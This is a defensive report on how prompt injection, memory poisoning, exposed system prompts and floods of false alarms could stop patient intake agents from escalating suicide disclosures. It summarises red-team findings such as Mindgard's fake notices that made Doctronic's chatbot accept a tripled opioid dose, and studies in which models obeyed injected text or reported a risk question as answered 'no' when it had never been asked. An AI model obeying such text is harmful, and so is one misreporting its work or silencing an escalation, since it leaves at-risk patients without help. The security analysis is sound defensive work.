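# Prompt injection in patient intake agents and the protection of crisis escalation

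## What an intake agent does and what its crisis path must do

An intake agent is a system built on a large language model that questions patients, records their answers and routes them before any clinician takes part. Clinics run these agents on websites, patient portals and telephone lines, for work that ranges from prescription refills to the first interview of someone seeking psychological therapy. A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. This allows it to hold a conversation, but it also allows text from the wrong source to redirect it, a weakness called prompt injection. People usually worry that prompt injection will leak data or cause an unauthorised action. In an intake agent, it could also prevent anyone from learning that a patient has mentioned thoughts of suicide.

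Some of these systems already work at scale. *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025), an assessment by NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and devices, reports that about 40% of England's NHS Talking Therapies services for anxiety and depression used a chatbot called Limbic Access by July 2025. By April 2026 its supplier, Limbic, counted more than 500,000 patients assessed. HealthTech (2026) reported in August that Hartford HealthCare in Connecticut was on track to invite over a million adult patients to its PatientGPT by the end of the year. Utah has approved a pilot of AI prescription renewals under the *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. On 3 December, Hughes (2026) reported in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* that the institute would extend a voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina locations.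 The pilot had cut the share of calls going directly to triage nurses by nearly two-thirds. These figures measure reach, and not every invited patient will use PatientGPT. The Duke figure means that fewer callers speak to a nurse first, so more often only the agent is on the line when a caller says something alarming.

### One session from start to finish

Dana, a fictional patient, opens a telehealth clinic's chat at ten in the evening because her thyroid tablets are running out. The clinic's software has already started the conversation with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is hidden from Dana. *Use agentic self-service*, AWS's manual for Amazon's contact-centre agents, recommends that this prompt have sections for the agent's identity, manner of reply, goals, procedures, restrictions and triggers for passing a customer to a human.

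Her first message asks for a refill. The software adds it below the system prompt and fetches whatever seems relevant: the clinic's refill policy, her medication list, a letter from her previous hospital, and notes the agent stored when she used the chat in the spring. Agents vary in how much they can fetch. HealthLeaders reported that Hartford's PatientGPT can access a patient's medical history, medications and visits once the patient logs in to the portal. *The Intelligent Front Door*, by K Health, a supplier of intake agents, describes a policy document in which the clinic sets where patients go.

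The model checks whether the prescription is due by making a tool call. It writes a short structured request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result is added to the conversation as more text. Amazon's agents can make several such calls in sequence, including ones that change records.

The agent then works through its questions. When it asks about sleep, Dana writes that she hardly gets any and that some nights she can't see the point of carrying on. The refill goes through, and the model writes a summary for the clinician who will look at the case in the morning.

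For many intake agents, that summary is the main product. At Penn Medicine, K Health's agents turn symptoms and history into a structured summary inside the clinician's normal software. In MedCity News' *Why Penn Medicine Is Deploying AI Agents for Patient Intake* (2026), the company's co-founder compares the agent to a medical resident presenting a case to the attending physician. Limbic Access collects symptoms and questionnaire scores and produces a report that includes risk levels. One of its questionnaires is the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale. The last question asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, which gives the service one structured answer about risk in addition to the patient's free text.

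A clinician who reads such a summary needs to know which questions the agent asked. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake*, had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, conduct ten interviews with simulated psychiatric patients and complete a form from each transcript. When the interview had not covered a topic, the model gave a definite answer in 21 of 37 cases, compared with 5 of 18 for human clinicians. Every such answer was "no", and nearly all were right, because "no" is the usual answer to most questions on that form, such as those about substance use. If the model did the same for self-harm, the clinician would see a reassuring "no" even though the agent had never asked about it.

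### One stream of text

By the end of the session, the model has received the clinic's instructions, Dana's messages, the refill policy, the old hospital's letter, the notes from spring and the output of the prescription database. All of it arrives as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and produces. Labels mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give the operator's part more weight. But the labels are also tokens in the sequence, and the extra weight is a learned tendency that the right text can overcome. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that a model doesn't distinguish between data and instructions internally and only predicts the next token.

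The old telephone network had a similar problem. It carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could command the switch. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) recounts that AT&T fixed this by sending the commands on a separate channel, which became a standard in the 1980s. Databases have a comparable fix, the parameterised query, which prevents the database from executing a user's input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, and David C thinks it very possible that they never will. On this view, designers can make an attack less likely and less damaging, but a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

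Prompt injection is text that a model treats as instructions even though its source has no authority to give them. Dana may ask the agent to reply in Spanish, and it should, but she has no authority over the format of the clinician's summary. If she tells the agent to write the summary as a limerick and it does, that is a prompt injection, called direct because the user typed it.

An indirect injection is hidden in other content that the agent reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. In a clinic, the line could be in the letter from Dana's old hospital without Dana knowing. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists imported clinical notes and external documents as places where an injection could be hidden.

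A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to do something its training or rules forbid, often through role-play or a hypothetical frame. For example, if the clinic forbids its agent to discuss football, a patient might get a match prediction by asking it to play a radio commentator. Many jailbreaks are also direct injections. The limerick was not a jailbreak because no rule forbade the agent to write verse.

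A guardrail is any rule, filter or check meant to keep the agent's behaviour safe. Guardrail suppression happens when something in the input stops a guardrail from acting, whether or not anyone intended it. For someone building a crisis path, the effect matters more than the intention. Suppose the system prompt requires a question about allergies before every refill, but the model skips it because a nurse's old note in the record mentions that Dana dislikes repeated questions. The model could skip a question about her safety in the same way, without anyone having attacked the agent.

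### The five links of the crisis path

Dana's remark about not seeing the point of carrying on may be a passing complaint about insomnia or the only warning she gives. The crisis path consists of five steps, from a patient's disclosure to a human response.

1. Detect. A component called the detector marks the message or the session as a possible crisis. Dana's sentence is oblique, and it came in answer to a question about sleep.
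2. Decide. The system settles what the sign calls for: a call within minutes, say, or a clinician's review the same night. It also settles whether the refill questions should stop.
3. Notify. The alarm reaches a particular person who is on duty at ten in the evening.
4. Respond. That person contacts Dana, finds out how much danger she is in and gets her the help she needs.
5. Confirm. The system records that the contact took place. Until it has that record, it treats the case as open and tries someone else.

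According to NICE, when a referral to NHS Talking Therapies raises concerns about risk, a healthcare professional contacts the person to ensure their safety, gather more information and direct them to appropriate services. An agent that takes over the start of this process must pass the concern to that professional.

A system can identify a safety concern and still respond to it badly. In ten interviews run by Shi and colleagues, GPT-4o identified the patient's safety concern nine times, while clinicians did so in three of six sessions. But in six of its ten interviews, the model changed the subject after a disclosure without acknowledging it, and in a seventh it acknowledged the disclosure and then changed the subject. Only three of its nine identifications included qualifying detail, compared with two of the clinicians' three. The samples are tiny, the patients were simulated and the model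 is old, so the rates themselves should carry little weight. The gap between noticing and responding still deserves attention, because a test that measured only whether a model can spot a crisis would have scored this one highly.

### When the model has to raise its own alarm

In a common design, the model that conducts the interview also handles the first steps of the crisis path. Amazon's default self-service agent illustrates the mechanism with two tools for ending its part of a conversation, Complete and Escalate. Written instructions specify when the model should use each. If the model calls Escalate, the AI conversation ends, and the surrounding program reads the tool's name and transfers the customer to a queue for a human. If the model calls Complete, the program disconnects.

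AWS also offers a sample list of reasons for escalating: a complex request, a technical issue, frustration, a policy exception, a matter out of scope, or "other". The list omits danger to the customer's life, which is understandable in a general manual whose running example is a hotel booking, but a clinic that starts from the template has to add it.

So for Dana to reach a person, the model must recognise her sentence as a possible crisis, judge that it outranks the refill and write the right tool call. If it writes Complete instead, the chat ends normally and the log records a successful refill. Escalation therefore depends on the model, the one component that injected text can steer. Even a correct call only places Dana in a queue. A handoff here means the transfer of a patient to a human who has accepted responsibility, and at ten in the evening there may be nobody available to accept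 it.

Hospital teams have built the same thing with a prompt alone. *Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation of a Patient-Facing Social Determinants of Health Chatbot* (Maw et al., 2026) evaluates an agent that asks emergency patients about housing, money and safety at home. Its system prompt contained a "Mandatory Hardstop Protocol", an instruction to end the interview and alert the care team in an emergency. A social worker played 27 patients, and three clinicians rated the transcripts. Their ratings of how the agent recognised and responded to danger were 69% favourable overall, but only 42% favourable in the four urgent cases. The team attributes the low scores to the design, since the raters expected more questions in a crisis and the agent was instructed to stop asking. That can't be the whole explanation, because the raters also complained that the agent did not apply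 the hard stop consistently.

Some operators don't rely on the model alone for escalation. AWS describes specific guardrails and manual escalation paths at each state of the decision tree in its health-care agent. Hartford has a second AI agent review whether conversations went to the right place. The design in *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap* (2026) uses hard-coded triggers that work independently of the language model. In *Safety of Patient-Facing Agentic AI* (2026), an expert group convened by Jayaraman, Kumar and colleagues asks for clear escalation paths and "red-teamed" triggers, which testers have deliberately tried to defeat.

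### Four ways to count errors

Comparing such designs requires numbers, but a single accuracy figure omits most of the important information. The counts below are invented and describe 10,000 sessions, 100 of which involve a real crisis.

| | Real crisis | No crisis | All sessions | Real crises that got the required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector raised an alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 | 72 |
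| Detector stayed silent | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 75 |

Sensitivity is the share of real crises that the detector flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-crises that it does not flag, here 9,405 of 9,900, or 95%. Measuring both requires a test set that includes crises and non-crises. Shi and colleagues could report only sensitivity, because all their simulated patients had a safety concern.

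Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are real crises, here 90 of 585, or about 15%. Staff who answer these alarms will find no crisis in more than five out of six, even though the detector does well on the first two measures. Positive predictive value depends on how common crises are. If only 10 sessions in 10,000 involved a crisis, the same detector's value would fall below 2%.

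The end-to-end miss rate is the share of real crises in which no layer delivered the required response. In the table, 72 of the flagged patients received that response, as did three whom the detector missed, because a clinician read the summary in time and called. The other 25 received nothing, so the miss rate is 25%. The detector had flagged 18 of those 25.

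## Mapping who and what can silence an escalation

The end-to-end miss rate measures how many patients nobody reached, but not why. Builders can look for the causes before launch by making a threat map. The map lists everything that can put text in front of the agent or alter the software around it, along with which of the five links each source could break.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) developed a procedure of this kind for a health-care assistant in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*. They draw the system's components, mark eight zones of trust (including the user, the health-care platform and external resources), and treat every data flow between zones as a possible attack path. For each path, they record the precondition that makes the attack possible, its execution and its final impact. They then score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two.

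The procedure needs some changes before it suits a crisis path. Its three attacker goals are interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and disrupting access, so the builder has to add a fourth, preventing a response when a patient discloses a crisis. Life-threatening harm scores 5 for impact, so every way of silencing an escalation gets a 5 and they differ only in likelihood. Nagaraja and Bahsi estimate likelihood from the knowledge and skill an attacker would need. That works badly for failures without an attacker, where a clinic should ask how often the triggering conditions occur. Nagaraja and Bahsi also assume that data flows within a zone are safe. Taken literally, this would exempt the notes an agent writes for itself, which are one of the worst places for false content to be stored.

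With those changes, the work goes as follows.

1. Capture everything the model receives in one full session, from the system prompt to the last tool result. Mark each stretch of text with the people and programs that could have written it.
2. Add the software that handles the text or the alarm on its way, such as the web page, a translation service and the program that sends alerts.
3. Take each source through detect, decide, notify, respond and confirm, and ask how it could break each link.
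4. For every break, write down the precondition, execution and impact, and score it.

In the example of the letter from Dana's old hospital, the precondition is that the agent reads imported letters in full. The execution is a passage in the letter that makes the question of self-harm look settled. The impact is that the agent skips the question and no alarm goes out. A clinic might give this attack a likelihood of 3, for a score of 15. Tampering with the alert program requires an intruder, so it might get a likelihood of 2 and a score of 10.

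### The people at the keyboard

The patient has more influence over the crisis path than any outsider, and sometimes has a reason to use it, such as fear of the police or of a hospital admission. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots with 50 profiles of simulated patients in distress. One is a 29-year-old father in a rural area, newly sober and depressed, who distrusts the health system. He presses the chatbot to act as his private sponsor or case manager, and asks it to tell no authority and keep no record. If an intake agent agrees, the notify link breaks even though the agent has understood him correctly.

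Other patients disclose something and then say it was a joke or part of a story they are writing, which is sometimes true. *TRACE* (2026), a work on conversations that become harmful over several turns, includes a defensive prompt that tells the model to check whether earlier turns set up a fictional context, a claim of authority or a change of persona that alters the meaning of the current message. The check is useful in intake, but the prompt's instruction to decline a dangerous request is wrong there, because a patient who has half-disclosed a crisis needs a person to follow up.

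Warning signs can also be spread across conversations that each look harmless on their own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one approach, in which a model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, called safety summaries, and ChatGPT uses them in later chats for a limited time. Without something similar, an intake agent handles a refill request without knowing about a worrying remark the patient made last week. But the summaries are also text that the model reads, and they may contain errors, since they scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in OpenAI's evaluations, so they belong on the map with every other stored note.

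A patient can break the last two links without affecting the model, for instance by giving a wrong phone number or claiming that a friend has already arrived.

Anyone with the patient's phone or password can write in the patient's name. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, list three ways to compromise the channel that carries prompts: a malicious user, a hijacked session and intercepted traffic. The first two take little skill within a household. A controlling partner could answer "no" to the self-harm question, or pick up when the clinician calls and insist that all is well. The record would then show a completed contact, so the system would close the case. A well-meaning parent who fills in a teenager's questionnaire may also suppress a disclosure.

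If many patients' sessions feed one shared memory, strangers gain similar influence over a patient's session. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) examines this danger in agents that work with health records. A user with no special privileges can plant an entry through queries alone, and the agent may retrieve it later while serving someone else.

### Documents and the agent's own notes

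Text that imitates a clinician's judgement doesn't look odd in a referral letter the way a hidden command does. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) gives the example of a newborn exposed to HIV. A team of AI agents first recommended preventive medication. The researchers then added a note that cited expert consensus but contained no instruction for a filter to detect, and the team recommended reassurance instead.

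The agents failed to correct one another because they all read the same record. In one configuration tested, most agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of the records without an attack and in almost two thirds with one. The tests used exam questions rather than crises, and the researchers did not study how the attack text would get into a record. Still, the mechanism matters to a clinic that, like Hartford, uses a second agent to review the first one's routing, because the second agent adds little protection if both agents read the same false note.

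An honest note can do the same damage once it is out of date. If a nurse wrote a year ago that Dana was low but not at risk, that note could lead the agent to treat tonight's remark as nothing new.

The agent's own notes are harder to guard against because they may keep no record of where their content came from. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) added hostile text to a single tool result and followed it through later sessions. When a session ends, the memory system may save the text word for word, rewrite it or keep a fragment. Before the next session, it retrieves whatever seems relevant and places it in front of the user's request. An instruction from a stranger's email can therefore return as the user's own preference. If the agent acts on it, the memory system may also store a record of that action, creating a second entry through which the hostile text can return.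 All five memory systems tested were susceptible, though to very different degrees. The tasks came from office work, travel, banking and workplace messaging, but the mechanism isn't specific to those fields. In Dana's case, a line in the hospital's letter could come back as her supposed wish not to discuss her mood.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hidden in Memory* that false memories of this kind, in their case fabricated facts about the user, can lie dormant for several conversations. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that agents retrieve stored entries without verifying their origin, and that existing defences against prompt injection do not solve the problem. Checking each incoming document is therefore not enough, since the harmful text may already be in the agent's memory.

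An agent's memory can also drift without any hostile text. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) describes how a user's ordinary requests for quicker, less hedged answers gradually shifted the stored files of OpenClaw, a personal agent, towards acting directly and confirming less. A patient who complains each month about repetitive questions could have the same effect on an intake agent.

### The Doctronic test

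Testers found several of these weaknesses in a working product. Doctronic, a New York telehealth company, runs a public medical chatbot and supplies the AI for Utah's prescription-renewal pilot. In January 2026 Mindgard, a London firm that sells AI security tools, got the public chatbot to accept invented official notices.

Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* reports that the chatbot came to treat COVID-19 vaccines as suspended, a tripled dose of the opioid OxyContin as standard, and methamphetamine as an unrestricted therapy. It also accepted a false notice, supposedly from Utah's AI office, that lifted all safety restrictions on AI systems. Mindgard reported no test of crisis escalation, but a notice lifting every restriction would also cover the crisis rule.

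The tripled dose appeared in the summary that a physician receives before a video visit, where it looked like the system's recommendation rather than a patient's demand. The software then stored that summary and added it to the system prompt of later chats as medical history, so a new session began with the false dose even if the user had deleted the original chat. If the false content had been about a patient's suicide risk, both the physician and the next session would have received it.

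Mindgard also found that when the chatbot blocked a harmful conversation, the user could reopen it and carry on. A crisis alarm needs to stay on until an authorised person clears it. A user could also tamper with a chat and leave it for someone else in the household, who might not know what had been done.

Doctronic disputed what the test showed about patients. In Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, its co-chief executive Matt Pavelle said that a licensed physician reviews prescriptions nationwide before authorisation, and that all the company's programmes exclude controlled substances, whatever a conversation or note contains. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, he added that the Utah system has a different structure, which takes medications from the patient's records, renews only existing prescriptions, checks doses against outside databases and passes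 anomalies to a physician. He described Mindgard's result as unsafe text in a single session that changed nothing for other users. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, replied that the firm could neither prove nor disprove that another version existed.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged that a third-party report had found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use. It concluded that the pilot's guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users", and that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for an immediate suspension. The state refused, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician still reviewed every renewal before it went to a pharmacy.

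These replies are persuasive about prescribing, because a fixed drug list and an outside dose check keep working whatever the chatbot writes. Pavelle's "single session" description is harder to reconcile with the stored summary, though Mindgard did not report any effect on other people's accounts.

Some patients in the pilot will disclose a crisis, and neither the drug list nor the dose check protects those disclosures. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the list has 192 drugs and that depression is among the conditions they treat. The state's letter requires automatic escalation when a case is complex, contains conflicting information or falls outside the guidelines. It doesn't mention suicidal thoughts, which would have to count as one of these. The most relevant safeguard is a second AI layer that monitors conversations for emergencies and can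 intervene. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-chief executive, calls it the "guardian". Its value for a crisis path depends on whether it reads the patient's own words or the chatbot's notes. "Typical users" is a poor standard here, because a patient trying to hide a crisis can behave much like an attacker.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* later reported that the pilot was still in its first phase and that the state had begun an independent review. Physicians had agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew, but this figure does not cover crises. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported that by October the state's programme also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

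### The exposed patient chatbot

A clinic can lose control of its instructions without anyone fooling the model. In *When RAG Chatbots Expose Their Backend*, Madrid-García and Rujas (2026) examined an unnamed public chatbot that used eight documents to answer patients' questions about an undisclosed disease. They tried eight ways of getting its system prompt through conversation, and the chatbot generally deflected them.

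A visitor's browser sent the chatbot's full system prompt, the choice of model and the search settings with every question, so anyone could see them with the browser's built-in developer tools. Anyone could also read the 1,000 most recent conversations without logging in, although the chatbot stored no chat histories according to its published description. The application went offline after the researchers reported the faults in April 2026.

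Changing the prompt endangers a crisis path more than reading it does. If a server uses whatever prompt the browser sends, a faulty script, a browser extension or a curious visitor can remove the escalation rule before the prompt reaches the model. Madrid-García and Rujas only read data, so it is unknown whether this server would have accepted an edited prompt. They found that the prompt was described publicly as validated and patient-centred, but was actually short and generic and lacked the safety instructions that the description implied. A clinic that trusted the description would have relied on rules that the model never received.

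Leaked conversations also threaten crisis escalation. Madrid-García and Rujas warn that such failures can make patients less willing to disclose information, and a detector can't flag signs of crisis that patients withhold.

Middleware, the software that passes data between the browser, the model and the clinic's other systems, can fail in more ordinary ways. A translation service may render an indirect remark about dying as a complaint about tiredness. A routing rule may keep sending alerts to the inbox of a nurse who has left the clinic. In both cases, nobody would contact the patient even if the model did everything right.

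### Rules that wear down

Models sometimes stop following a rule simply because the conversation goes on. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, Zhu and Yuan (2026) gave seven models rules to follow through long dialogues. When a model broke a rule, they checked whether it could still recall it, and in 88.6% of failures it could. The results varied widely, and one especially brittle model accounted for many of the failures. Even so, testers can't rely on asking an agent late in a session whether it remembers its crisis instruction, because the answer shows little about whether the agent will follow it.

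*SEQUOR* (2026) found a similar decline in 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each, where models followed users' constraints less accurately as the conversations grew longer. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), models gave fewer safe responses when users persisted with a harmful aim, even without using any jailbreak technique.

Distressed patients can exert that pressure without any harmful aim. In Cheng and colleagues' tests with simulated patients, chatbots first crossed a boundary after an average of 9.21 turns when the patients followed a fixed script, and after 4.64 when the patients adapted to each reply. Most often the chatbot promised certainty, for example by saying the patient would definitely be fine. The study did not measure failed escalations, but an agent that has just made such a promise would have to contradict it to call for help.

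By contrast, *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) tested a system built specifically to detect risk and found no significant decline in performance between conversations of up to 10 turns and those of 11 to 18. Eighteen turns is fairly short, and a non-significant difference doesn't prove that performance held steady. Still, the result makes it plausible that long conversations mainly degrade the model that has to keep the patient talking, and have less effect on a component with one narrow job.

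### False alarms as an attack

The crisis path can also fail because someone triggers it too often. Nagaraja and Bahsi list disruption of availability as one of three goals, mainly with access to records and decision support in mind. In a crisis path, staff time is likely to run out first.

Suppose the invented service with 10,000 sessions and 585 alarms handles that volume in a month. It gets about 20 alarms a day, which take one responder about six and a half hours at 20 minutes each. An attacker who scripts 60 false disclosures in an evening adds 20 hours of work, and a real patient at the back of the queue may wait until the next day. The end-to-end miss rate rises even though the detector is as sensitive as before. If the attacker repeats this every night for a month, positive predictive value falls from about 15% to below 4%, and staff may stop taking alarms seriously.

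Other routes do not require a script. Injected text in a policy document that every session retrieves could make the agent escalate every patient, and a faulty software update could do the same by accident. A single false alarm in someone else's name might bring emergency responders to that person's door, and repeated false alarms could lead staff to ignore the account.

Capping the number of alarms would be a bad remedy because it would also discard real ones. Madrid-García and Rujas recommend rate limits on every part of the server that accepts requests, which would block some of the flood before it reaches the detector. Those limits still have to let through a frightened patient who reloads the page ten times.

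### The completed map

The table below shows which links each source can reach directly at Dana's clinic, where the same model conducts the interview and raises the alarm. A dash means the source has no obvious direct route to that link. Nagaraja and Bahsi found that attack paths often converge on a few choke points, where one defence can block several paths. At the clinic, every source can affect the decision, and all except the flood of false alarms can do so through the interviewing model.

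| Source | Detect | Decide | Notify | Respond | Confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's system prompt | Omits the self-harm question | Lists no trigger for danger to life | Names a queue that is empty at night | – | Lets the agent close the case |
| Patient | Hides the disclosure or recasts it as fiction | Retracts it or plays it down | Persuades the agent to tell nobody | Gives a wrong number or doesn't answer | Claims that help has arrived |
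| Another person on the account | Answers in the patient's place | Explains the remark away | Ends the chat before the agent escalates | Takes the clinician's call | Vouches for the patient's safety |
| Uploaded or retrieved documents | Make the risk question look settled | Supply a false or outdated judgement | Give a wrong escalation procedure | Mislead the clinician who reads them | Suggest that someone has followed up |
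| Agent's earlier notes | Carry an old "no risk" forward | Turn a passing wish into a standing preference | Discourage the agent from contacting staff | Put false content in the clinician's summary | Present an old contact as a new one |
| Browser code and middleware | Lose or distort the patient's words | Remove the escalation rule | Drop or misroute the alert | Pass on wrong contact details | Record a delivered alert as a completed contact |
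| Long conversation | Buries early warning signs | Wears down the escalation rule | Leads the agent to reassure instead of alerting | – | – |
| Flood of false alarms | – | Pushes staff to raise the alarm threshold | Fills the queue | Uses up responders' time | Tempts staff to close cases unchecked |

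## How often attacks succeed, and how often crisis responses fail without one

The likelihood scores on a threat map are guesses until someone runs the attacks and counts how many succeed. Researchers have done this for medical advice and found that injected text easily changed what models told patients. Their experiments are less informative about whether injected text would stop a model from calling for help. Other researchers have counted how often chatbots mishandle a crisis when nobody is attacking them, and these failures are common enough to deserve builders' attention first.

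### Messages altered on their way to the model

Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, staged 216 conversations between a simulated patient and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each conversation had six turns. The patient asked for treatment in the third, the model gave its main recommendation in the fourth, the patient asked about safety in the fifth, and the model gave follow-up advice in the sixth. In half of the conversations, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's third-turn message just before it reached the model, and the other half were unaltered controls.

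In Lee and colleagues' threat model, the patient is the victim of a compromised browser extension or plug-in that rewrites what they typed. A clinic that screens only letters and retrieved documents would miss this attack, because the injected text arrives as part of the patient's message. The chatbot that Madrid-García and Rujas examined was also vulnerable through the browser.

The 12 scenarios ranged from red ginseng for high blood pressure to thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. The hidden text contained suggestions tailored to the patient's situation in the milder scenarios and invented research or guidelines in the most dangerous ones.

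The models recommended the unsafe treatment in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations, compared with 4 of the 108 controls. Two turns later, after the patient had asked about safety, the bad advice persisted in 75 of the attacked conversations. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini recommended the unsafe treatment every time. Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36 conversations and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. Its bad advice also persisted less often, in 14 conversations compared with 30 and 31 for the other two models. The 108 attacks are weaker evidence than the number suggests because they cover only 36 combinations of model and scenario, each run three times.

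In October 2025, Lee and colleagues tried the thalidomide scenario on three flagship models, this time placing the hidden text before the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in five of five runs each, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. In its remaining run, Sonnet began to use the injected content and then corrected itself. No control run produced the recommendation. This was a single scenario, and five successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate of about one half. But the results show that Haiku's refusals did not guarantee that a stronger model from the same company would refuse.

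The training data of the three small models ends between August 2023 and June 2024, and the flagships are more than a year old, so 94% is a poor estimate for a model that a clinic would choose today. It may be a better estimate for a model that a clinic chose two years ago and never replaced. Lee and colleagues picked the small models because health services with little money commonly use them.

More importantly, the experiment measured unsafe treatment advice, which doesn't show whether a model would escalate a crisis. In principle, a model could recommend the wrong drug and still alert a nurse when the patient mentions suicide, or give correct drug advice and alert nobody.

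### When an attack succeeds without serious harm

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) presents a larger benchmark of 9,697 medical cases. Most check whether a model is still useful on ordinary and ambiguous questions, and 1,226 are attacks. Of these, 644 are direct, placed in the user's message, and 582 are indirect, placed in a document that the model retrieves. The attacker never controls the system prompt. The researchers ran 13 open-weight models on a held-out tenth of the cases, which contained 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks.

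Another language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, graded each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical). A grade of 2 means that the answer could mislead, and 3 that it could cause serious harm. Two rates follow from the grades:

- The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases with a grade of 2 or more.
- The clinical harm event rate is the share with a grade of 3 or more.

The gap between the two rates is the share of cases graded exactly 2. "Success" is therefore a mild form of harm here, and the grader did not separately check whether the model had obeyed the injected text. The table gives both rates, in per cent, for a selection of models without added defences. The last two are commercial models that Lee, Jang and Choi queried in July 2026 as a limited check. These two have no success rate for direct attacks.

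| Model | Direct: attack success | Direct: serious harm | Indirect: attack success | Indirect: serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 77.6 | 65.7 | 53.1 | 7.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.0 | 86.6 | 59.4 | 37.5 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 89.6 | 71.6 | 71.9 | 15.6 |
| Meditron-70B | 97.0 | 94.0 | 81.2 | 53.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 62.7 | 40.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 70.1 | 54.7 | 0.0 |

Under direct attack, the rates of attack success and serious harm are fairly close. Under indirect attack they differ more, and the gap varies by model. Poisoned documents succeeded in 38 of 64 cases against Llama and 34 of 64 against Qwen, but they led to serious harm in 24 cases with Llama and only 5 with Qwen. A clinic that compared the models only on attack success would miss this difference in harm.

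Defences can also move the rates of attack success and serious harm in opposite directions. With the retrieved documents cleaned, attacks on the small model MedGemma-4B succeeded in one more case out of 64 and serious harm occurred in two fewer, but differences this small could easily be chance.

The absolute rates are not very reliable because they depend heavily on the grader. For direct attacks, the main grader found serious harm in 50% to 88% of its readable verdicts, depending on the model tested. When two other models regraded these attacks, a smaller model of the same family as the main grader found serious harm in 0% to 38%, and Mixtral-8x7B found it in at most 2%. The main grader also failed to return a readable verdict in more than a quarter of the attacked cases, and the researchers counted each of those as the worst possible harm. In a sensitivity analysis without this rule, Llama's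 rate falls from 86.6% to 34.3%. Two physicians who scored 300 answers agreed with each other about serious harm 97% of the time, but their agreement doesn't establish that the grader was right.

The direct and indirect attacks are also hard to compare because all 600 attacks on emergency-triage questions were direct, while the indirect ones concerned general information and clinical guidelines. The zeros for GPT-5.5 and Gemini are therefore weak evidence of how either model would handle a hospital letter that makes an urgent case look routine. The poisoned documents may have done less harm partly because the questions offered fewer opportunities for harm.

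One of the benchmark's five types of harm is "emergency downplay", the failure to escalate life-threatening symptoms, such as advising someone with a stroke to stay at home. Emergency triage questions were also consistently among the most vulnerable to direct attack. Emergency downplay is closer to a suppressed escalation than anything Lee and colleagues measured with their drug recommendations. But the headline rates combine all five types of harm, and the test assesses only the advice in a single answer, with no alert for the model to send or withhold and no one to receive it.

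### Refusing is not escalating

Model developers have worked hard on a related problem, stopping models from giving out information about self-harm. In 2025, researchers got past such safeguards in six widely available models by approaching the subject over several steps. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, repeated a published test of this type on six general models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and on Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the first author's employer, Slingshot AI. All seven resisted almost every attempt.

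This is progress, but it doesn't extend to every test of harmful content. On a second set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, Stamatis and colleagues found harmful content in 44% of GPT-5.1's responses, 29% of GPT-5.2's and 0.4% of Ash's. Slingshot has an interest in that comparison, and the general-purpose models ran without the system prompts and safeguards that a competent operator would add.

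Even a perfect score on both tests would leave the crisis path untested, because the tests only measure whether the model refuses. A model can pass a refusal test by replying with a polite sentence and changing the subject. In a crisis the same reply would be a failure, because the model has to call the Escalate tool, or whatever else triggers the alarm, at the right moment.

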